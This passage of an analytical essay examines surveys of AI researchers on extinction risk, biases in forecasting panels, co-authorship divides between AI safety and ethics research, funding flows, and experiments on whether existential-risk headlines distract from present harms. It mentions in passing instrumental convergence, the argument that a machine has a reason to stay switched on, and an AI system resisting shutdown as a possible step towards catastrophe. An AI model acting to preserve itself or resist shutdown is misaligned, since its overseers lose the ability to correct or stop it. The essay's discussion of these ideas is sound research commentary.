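Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has responded at length to the charge about who was willing to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very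 little" also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined because they feared extinction.

Another of the survey's results also suggests that activists did not dominate the sample. When asked why people worry about future risks from AI, 55% of respondents said the worries came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Even so, a small difference in willingness to respond could have moved the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose exactly half of all the researchers on the list held that view, and 17.4% of that half responded, compared with 12.6% of the others. The overall response rate would be 15%, as it was, and the worried half would supply 58% of the answers. If the gap were any larger, the median for the whole list would fall below 5%.

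The broader finding would hold even if the gap in response rates were much bigger. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, they would still make up about 41% of the list. The exact median is sensitive to who responds, but it is hard to believe that only a tiny faction of AI researchers sees a serious chance of disaster.

The later survey shows how much a median can exaggerate a shift in opinion. Between 2023 and 2024, the median chance that respondents gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their minds. Across all three versions of the question, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, which was enough to pass one half and move the median.

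The spread of estimates is more informative than the midpoint. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites what appears to be the same December 2024 survey, in which a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is fair as far as the size of the risk goes.

Researchers also put other dangers ahead of extinction when they can choose among several. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and between 69% and 72% thought the same of dangerous groups with powerful tools, authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality. For the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. Portfolio adds that when another team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open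 question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results don't contradict one another, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

### Ignorance or self-selection

Experts may disagree this much because some of them know more about the subject than others. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with 111 people, mostly academics in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about the risks.

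Many respondents had never encountered some AI safety concepts. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. It is the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Another unfamiliar concept was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the people who knew scalable oversight fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. In general, the people who knew least about AI safety worried least.

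Field thinks that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, and that many experts reject a crude version of the argument because nobody has shown them a better one.

Self-selection would produce the same pattern, because people who already fear AI have a reason to read about it and take jobs in AI safety, while people who think the fear is silly don't bother. People who know the most about astrology are more likely to believe in it, and the same is true of vaccines, so a link between knowledge and belief can't show whether the belief is true.

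Several details favour self-selection, or at least weaken the case for ignorance:

- The link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).
- Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in AI safety at Cambridge, which also funded the study. They were only 9% of the respondents, but their answers were far from everyone else's and could have produced part of the correlation.
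- Field also gave people a short text to read. An excerpt by Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI barely changed their opinions, and neither did the other texts. An excerpt is a small dose, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, it should have had some effect.
- In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else.

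Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with standard ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that ignorance explains their concern rather than other participants' lack of it.

Researchers' forecasts may also depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. They may also have joined because they already expected AGI, or have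 come to believe in what their employer sells.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no such divide. It made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. But only a quarter of its industry members work for the five big companies, so comparing the broader groups could easily hide a gap between those companies and universities.

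Whether forecasters specialise in the future of AI seems to affect their answers more than their profession does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among superforecasters.

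Forecasts of catastrophe differ even more, as the next table shows. The first three rows come from a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise.

| Forecasters | Outcome | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk, 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
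| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The last figure is about 66 times the first, but not only because different people answered. The later questions also cover disempowerment, and the 2022 study came before most people had used a chatbot. Comparing groups within that study avoids both problems, and there the specialists in existential risk gave a figure 12 times as high as the superforecasters. A minister who hears only from such specialists will get a very different impression of the danger from one who hears only from generalists.

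### Changing the mix

A panel's average forecast can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose everyone in group A gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and everyone in group B gives 20%. A panel with 90 members from A and 10 from B has an average of 56% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20). If the two groups have equal weight, the average is 40%. Changing the weights turns a forecast that AGI will probably arrive by 2040 into a forecast that it probably won't, even though nobody has changed their mind.

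Medians are even more sensitive. A panel of 51 people from A and 49 from B has a median of 60%, and replacing two people from A with two from B lowers it to 20%. For dates, AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve that gives the probability for every year, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the chance of extinction, it usually reports a median.

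Reweighting a real survey requires deciding whom the respondents should represent. Women made up about 10% of the researchers on AI Impacts' list but a little under 7% of the respondents, because they responded at two-thirds of the average rate. If women's average estimate of some risk were five percentage points lower than men's, reweighting the sample to match the list would lower the overall average by less than 0.2 points. Reweighting it to match humanity, which is half female, would lower the average by more than 2 points. AI Impacts can fairly say that its sample resembles the profession in this respect, though critics can fairly object that women are underrepresented in both.

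None of this shows which average is more accurate. In the invented example, the lopsided panel's 56% is more accurate than the balanced panel's 40% if a perfectly informed forecaster would give more than 48%, and less accurate if that forecaster would give less. Equal weights are fairer to the two groups, but they improve the forecast only if group B knows something that the lopsided panel has neglected.

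### Narrow and wrong are different charges

Track records are the obvious way to tell which forecasters know something, and the broad panels have been too cautious about recent progress. In the first months of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared even its hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The experts' question may have defined success a little differently, but the majority appears to have expected this at least four years too late. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent results on such tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

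The dates in AI Impacts' surveys have also moved earlier. In 2016 researchers expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task, and at the end of 2024 they expected to wait 18. Good forecasters are surprised in both directions, so a date that moves earlier in every round suggests that people were slow to accept the evidence. But in 2023 researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in both surveys, which suggests that the first group had been too optimistic about those tasks.

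AI has so far advanced less than the small group behind *AI 2027* expected and more than the large panel expected, at least on the measures anyone can check. The group had a better sense of direction than most experts, which makes it hard to dismiss them as cranks, but the dates they missed are a reason not to take their forecasts on faith.

A good record of forecasting AI's results on mathematics tests doesn't make someone a good judge of extinction risk. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A forecast that a machine will pass a certain test by a certain year meets that standard, but a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years doesn't in any useful way. If everyone is alive in ten years, the forecaster can say that survival was always the likelier outcome, and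 if everyone is dead, no one will be left to check the forecast. Forecasters can still earn trust by correctly predicting the steps that are supposed to lead to extinction, such as an AI system resisting shutdown or designing a working pathogen.

Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it looks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. It treats this consistency as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent. But the people who use these methods read the same news and often each other's forecasts. Metaculus's median date moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and the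 site's users can look up the expert surveys before forecasting. Forecasters can also all react to the same new model, rightly or wrongly.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that economists, historians of technology and cognitive scientists join the work. They also found that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Bringing in other disciplines may reveal something that forecasters have all missed, but it won't necessarily produce agreement.

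### Facts and what people will accept

The question of when a machine will be able to do a surgeon's job is factual, so the people to ask are those with the best record on similar questions, even if they all went to the same university. Making a panel more representative can make its forecast worse. Only 6% of the American public expected AI to master FrontierMath by 2030, so a panel that mirrored the public would have been less accurate than the experts were.

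Deciding whether a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth taking for the sake of new medicines requires a value judgment as well as a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people can accept the same forecast and want different policies because they have different aims and tolerance for risk. AI researchers themselves disagree about how fast AI should progress. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% preferred the current speed. Researchers' technical knowledge helps them predict what each speed would bring, but it gives them no greater right than a nurse or a farmer to decide which future is acceptable, since all of them would have to live in it.

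Many surveys mix the two kinds of question. When researchers say that deepfakes deserve more concern than an AI with the wrong goals, they may think deepfakes are more likely, worse, or both. Grace and colleagues say that their data can't separate these possibilities. A better survey would ask how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be, and what people would give up to avoid it. Specialists with good forecasting records could answer the first question, and a much wider group could answer the other two.

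Somebody also has to decide which outcomes to forecast, and Mitchell's complaint about the missing ethics conferences is strongest here. Adding their members might barely change the forecast date for machines that can do every task, but those members might ask how many people will lose welfare payments through automated decisions by 2030, or what will happen to the wages of workers who label data. These are factual questions with dates attached. If asked, superforecasters could answer them as readily as they answer questions about mathematics tests.

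## Who works with whom and who pays

Margaret Mitchell complained that AI Impacts left out the ethics conferences. Her complaint would matter less if the people who attend them also worked with safety researchers. Co-authorship records show how often they do, and grant records show who funds each field and whether money for one might have come at the other's expense.

### Counting collaborations

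Roytburg and Miller examined the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine were general conferences on AI or language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. From 102,329 papers, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to classify whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, based on its title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

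Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked every pair who had written a paper together.

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In this network, it is measured as the share of links that join two authors from the same field, which was 83.1% overall. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and the figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

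Roytburg and Miller wrongly describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively in one field. In fact, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, had mixed records. If the calculation covered only exclusive authors, homophily would also be 100%, because a joint paper by a safety author and an ethics author would give at least one of them a mixed record.

The three percentages fit together only if every author belongs to one of two sides. If 73.5% of safety authors' links stay within safety, there are 2.77 such links for every link between the fields (0.735 ÷ 0.265). The ethics figure implies another 2.14 within ethics. So 4.92 of every 5.92 links stay within a field, which is 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned the mixed authors to a side, presumably the one they leaned towards. A researcher with three safety papers and one on racial bias would then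 count as a safety author, and her work with a similar colleague would count as staying within the field.

If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would be within a field, so 83.1% looks very high. But some of the difference comes from the method, because the same papers determine both who is linked and which field each author belongs to. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides each paper's field, and authors belong to the field of most of their papers. Two authors who share one paper will then be in the same field 62.5% of the time, even with no preference. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they shuffled the authors' field labels or rewired the links. Both changes remove the agreement created by the method, so the comparisons can't separate it from a real preference. Shuffling the papers' labels would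 have been a fairer test. The two fields are probably divided, but less sharply than 83.1% suggests.

### The people in between

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0%. According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in the results the 5% refers to authors.

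They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few brokers, but little of that concentration is specific to safety and ethics. When they shuffled the authors' labels at random, the figures were still 86.4% and 52.9%. In a network like this, well-connected people are links in most of the short chains between almost any two groups.

The distances between authors are more informative. Of the pairs that join a safety author with an ethics author, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors are less likely to be within five steps of one another than of safety authors. This hardly fits the picture of two rival camps. The ethics keywords range from predictive policing to copyright, and people who study such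 different things have little reason to write papers together. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) similarly argues that the supposed camps overlap in their opinions, disagree internally and leave out many people.

### Has safety crowded out ethics at conferences?

Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Safety and ethics papers were about equally common, which is evidence that safety has not crowded out ethics.

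However, the even split partly reflects the choice of conferences. The two that specialise in ethics, AIES and FAccT, supplied 1,349 of the papers. If all of those were ethics papers, the other ten conferences published only about 1,600 ethics papers, compared with nearly 2,900 on safety. The true number of ethics papers may be higher, though, because in a test the keywords missed 20% of known ethics papers and only 9% of known safety papers. A six-year total also can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

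The 2,874 safety papers cover more than catastrophe. The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "jailbreaking", "explainability", "testing" and "validation". The instructions to the language model gave an example of a safety paper, which was about a method for making language models produce less harmful content. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would welcome this broad definition. But it means that the growth of "safety" at conferences could partly come from work on present harms.

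The study also leaves out preprints and laboratories' own reports. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they aren't peer-reviewed and because many later appear at conferences, so including them could count the same work twice. These omissions affect safety research more than ethics research because researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts.

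For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they added papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and MIRI, to an earlier collection. Only 383 of their 1,780 safety papers came from that mostly peer-reviewed collection. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences. The totals are almost equal because of how they gathered the papers, so the similarity isn't further evidence of balance.

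Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the papers were about rather than who wrote them. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers with anticipating what capable systems might do. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so they can evidently work on the same problem without working together.

### A smaller community inside the field

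Co-authorship is a poor guide to who produces the influential forecasts. About 9,600 of the researchers Roytburg and Miller studied wrote only safety papers. That is far too many people to form a close-knit circle, and most of them have probably never published a timeline.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied a smaller community in their ethnography *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which appeared in the journal *First Monday*. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several groups together, and describe four ways in which the community develops and spreads its ideas:

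- career advice and web forums;
- forecasts about AI;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

A student might get career advice from one part of the community, discuss forecasts on its forums, enter a contest with a cash prize and then take a job in the field. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, says in a summary of a talk by Ahmed that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing voice in global debates. This evidence supports the authorship claim better than a count of papers would, because it covers forecasting and how people enter the field. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more tightly knit than, say, AI ethics or academic economics, which also have their own conferences, prizes and job networks.

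In the introduction to the same issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (reported in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If so, the limits must apply to the content of ethics papers rather than their number, since conferences published nearly 3,000 in six years.

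### AlgorithmWatch's argument

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch shares O'Sullivan's objection to treating AGI as inevitable. It adds that debating how to align an AGI assumed to be coming distracts from democratic government, corporate accountability and the environment by making them seem less urgent.

Their example is a 2025 essay on the "intelligence explosion" by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. It discusses new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and the government of digital beings, but not the environmental harm from data centres' energy use. This is a fair criticism, though the essay's discussion of autocracies does address a threat to democracy.

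Loi and colleagues also suspect longtermists of neglecting dangers that build up in steps, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy and then the cooperation needed to prevent a catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They acknowledge that empirical research is needed to establish how common this bias is.

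Their strongest claim is that dialogue between the two sides is impossible as long as longtermists multiply small probabilities by vast future populations, because extinction then outweighs everything else. That follows if funders let this calculation decide their grants, but Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety, did not. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 survey of grants, only about 12% of its giving had gone to AI safety, and the rest to other causes such as global health and farm animals.

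### Checking the $336 million

Loi and colleagues support their claim that the AGI frame attracts money by saying that Open Philanthropy "has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment". Their sentence begins with "Since 2023", which refers to grants by OpenAI, but a reader could easily think it also applies to Open Philanthropy's $336 million.

The figure comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which uses Open Philanthropy's public grant database. The figure covers all years since 2017, and the total for 2023 alone was about $46 million. The description "focused on alignment" is also too narrow, because Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants included $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which mostly measures trends in AI.

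Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A copy of its AI fund's web page, which Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, lists more than 480 grants. At the earlier average of $1.67 million each, those would be worth about $800 million. Yearly estimates give a similar total if the $336 million runs to the end of 2023, since the funder then gave about $64 million in 2024 and $400 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies on public grants and describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The match is partly luck, since the average grant may have changed and the sources may define AI safety differently. Still, $336 million seems about right for the earlier years, but well below what the funder had given by the end of 2025.

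This growth doesn't seem to have come at the expense of the funder's other causes. According to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, the funder directed over $650 million to all causes in 2024, and the *Bulletin* puts the 2025 total at around $1 billion. Subtracting the AI grants leaves roughly $590 million in 2024 and $600 million in 2025. If some AI grants in 2024 fell outside the narrower definition, spending on other causes grew slightly more than these figures suggest.

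### Comparing like with like

The table gives single-year figures where possible, because a seven-year total is hard to compare with a company's budget for one year. The 2023 grants to the ethics groups (the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR) cover two or three years.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), AI safety | $46 million | $400 million |
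| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI safety | $30 million | $35 million |
| New Ford and MacArthur Foundation grants to three AI ethics groups | $3.3 million | No comparable figure |
| Investment in AI companies | $25.2 billion in generative AI | Up to $40 billion in OpenAI alone |

The ethics row greatly understates that field's funding, because it covers only three groups and two foundations. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but didn't say over how many years they would spend it. Over five years, it would be $40 million a year, close to what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023 but a tenth of what it spent in 2025.

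Critics who complain of a resource imbalance therefore probably have a stronger case now than when they first made it. Bristow and colleagues note that some people on the safety side dispute that there is one. That position is harder to defend for philanthropy, with $400 million coming from one funder in a single year. But universities and governments also pay for ethics research, and nobody seems to have added up what they spend.

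AI safety and AI ethics both receive far less money than AI companies. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year. Adding this to the main philanthropic funds gives roughly $112 million for AI safety in 2023. Investment in generative AI that year was more than 200 times as large. An ethics researcher who leaves for a better-paid job is much more likely to join an organization building AI than one studying its existential risks.

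The money for safety also comes from few people. The funders for which the *Bulletin* gives a 2025 figure spent about $540 million in total, though some of that is counted twice, and Coefficient Giving provided about three-quarters of it. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. This supports part of the authorship claim, since two donors have a great deal of influence over which safety research exists, but it doesn't show that they influence what the researchers conclude.

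Public money can follow private money. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, ran a $20 million programme on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. If the private contribution persuaded the agency to spend the other $15 million on AI safety, other research may have lost funding, though not necessarily research on AI ethics.

### A fellow in the Senate

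Funders can also pay for people to work in government. Loi and colleagues report that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI through "Insight Forums" in 2023 and 2024. Loi and colleagues say that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels", and that such placements are less transparent than European lobbying rules would typically require.

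The case shows that a foundation with a strong interest in AI had access to a senator's office, because it paid for a member of the staff who draft his legislation and advise him on how to vote. This doesn't establish influence, since Loi and colleagues don't say what Katz advised or what Heinrich would have done without him. A senator also has 20 to 50 personal staff, many of whom talk to lobbyists. Better evidence of influence would be a draft bill that changed after a fellow arrived, or a comparison between offices that took fellows and similar offices that didn't. Requiring senators to disclose who pays their advisers would be reasonable even without such evidence.

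### Looking for displacement

At the end of 2023, a writer who works in AI governance and sympathizes more with AI safety than with AI ethics checked whether attention to existential risk had taken anything away from efforts to address present harms. The writer looked at several kinds of evidence and found little sign that it had.

In the second half of the year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit was the main exception to this policy focus. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together.

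The writer also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The writer called copyright the one possible exception, but the estimate for "AI ethics" also suggests a small loss of interest. The writer adjusted for changes in interest in AI generally, but assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of search, and admitted that this was unrealistic.

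Prominent critics of the AI industry also gained Twitter followers faster than before, and the Ford and MacArthur Foundations kept supporting ethics groups. In 2021, Ford awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and it later awarded the group $1.33 million over three. But new grants from the two foundations to the three groups in the table rose only from $3.1 million in 2021 to $3.3 million in 2023. These totals are evidence against a collapse in funding, but they show little growth for a period in which AI became front-page news.

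These indicators miss several ways that ethics work could have lost time or funding. A critic who appears on television to argue against talk of extinction will gain followers and be searched for more often, but may have less time to study bias. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so decisions made in 2023 may have reflected earlier priorities. The indicators also don't cover budgets inside companies. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observe that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting "trust and safety" work. If the companies moved money from one to the other, that would be the kind of displacement critics describe, but they may also have been cutting costs for unrelated reasons.

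Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025. They thought both companies were putting substantial resources into speculative scenarios, and saw fewer openings for research on AI's effects on society. They gave no counts, and a single day's advertisements can't show whether the balance had changed.

Newer figures exist for safety funding, but there seems to be no comparable series for ethics. The *Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving to spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to spend $250 million. The foundation's plans include biosecurity and model safety, but also AI's impact on young people, which ethics researchers study too, so some of them might benefit. Researchers in either field who depend on the foundation will have funding that depends on OpenAI's value, and may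 find it harder to say that OpenAI should stop.

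## Experiments on what risk stories do to readers

Experiments are the best evidence on the distraction claim as it applies to individuals, that reading a story about extinction makes someone care less about bias. They assign readings at random, so if the groups are large, they will be alike in almost everything else, and a difference in their answers probably comes from the reading. Grant totals and search trends can't show this effect, because people who read such stories differ from people who don't.

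### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi started from real news headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the tone would stay the same whatever the subject. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then answered up to three kinds of question about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits:

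- **Capability:** how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact in Study 2 and asked about all three in Study 3.

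The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The P value is the probability of getting a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The last column adjusts the P value for the number of things the researchers tested.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
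| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
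| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not make people rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1, the immediate-harm rating also rose, by almost two-thirds as much, so reading about catastrophe may have made some people more worried about AI in general.

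The exception is the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The distraction claim predicts such a drop. People may have thought a biased hiring program mattered less after reading about the end of humanity.

### Why the number of tests matters

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they put them on record in advance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. At that threshold, a treatment that does nothing will appear to work in one test out of 20 on average. If the headlines had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, for the 27 hypotheses in Study 2, and about 97% for all 69.

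Adjusting for multiple tests raises the P values. The crudest method multiplies each one by the number of tests, so a P value of 0.002 in a set of 27 becomes 0.054. Without such a correction, researchers who tested enough outcomes could nearly always find one that supported their hypothesis.

But adjusting for multiple outcomes favors a null finding, because it makes every effect harder to establish, including distraction. If impact had been the only outcome in Study 2, a fall of 0.42 with a P value below 0.005 would have looked like strong evidence for the critics. Even after adjustment, the P value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The better reason to doubt the fall is that Study 3 measured impact again and didn't find one.

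The published figures give a rough idea of how much distraction could have gone unnoticed. In Study 3, a change of +0.11 points with a P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. A large effect on the average reader therefore seems unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The article's title, which states that these narratives "do not distract", is a little stronger than these figures support.

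The two studies also differ by 0.53 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement from each category. In Study 3, everyone was American and rated all the statements. Either difference might explain the gap. Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, so someone could check whether the fall came mainly from the British participants.

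### What a rating leaves out

Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are hard to take literally, since extinction would do far more harm than the loss of a career. People may have been reluctant to give the highest ratings to something they didn't believe would happen, or a ten-point scale may be too narrow to show the difference between a biased algorithm and extinction. In either case, the impact ratings are a crude measure of what people care about.

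By the time of the first study, the extinction statement and the pause letter, both from 2023, had been in the news for months. If that coverage had distracted people from present harms, it would have distracted all four groups, including the control group, so the experiment could only measure the effect of five more headlines.

Comparing those headlines with no headlines also misses a harm that matters to critics. Front-page space is limited, so an editor who runs a story about extinction may be dropping one about faulty welfare software, and readers can't become concerned about a story that never appeared. Comparing the group that read about existential risk with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to the editor's choice.

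There is a bigger gap between concern and resources, because a cause can lose money even when concern about it stays the same. Suppose a donor divides $60 in proportion to her concern. She rates her concern about present harms at 4 and about extinction at 2, so present harms get $40. If she reads something that raises her extinction rating to 4, each cause gets $30. She is as worried about present harms as before but gives a quarter less to fight them. With a rise the size of the one in Study 3, from 2 to 2.25, present harms would lose only $1.60.

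An experimenter could test for such a shift directly by giving people a fixed sum to divide between charities. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. This is closer to behaviour than a rating, but signing a petition for one cause doesn't use up anything another cause needs.

### Nearer dates

Some warnings are about when AI will arrive rather than what it will do. If the urgency O'Sullivan describes spreads to ordinary people, forecasts of an earlier arrival should make them more worried and more willing to support drastic policies.

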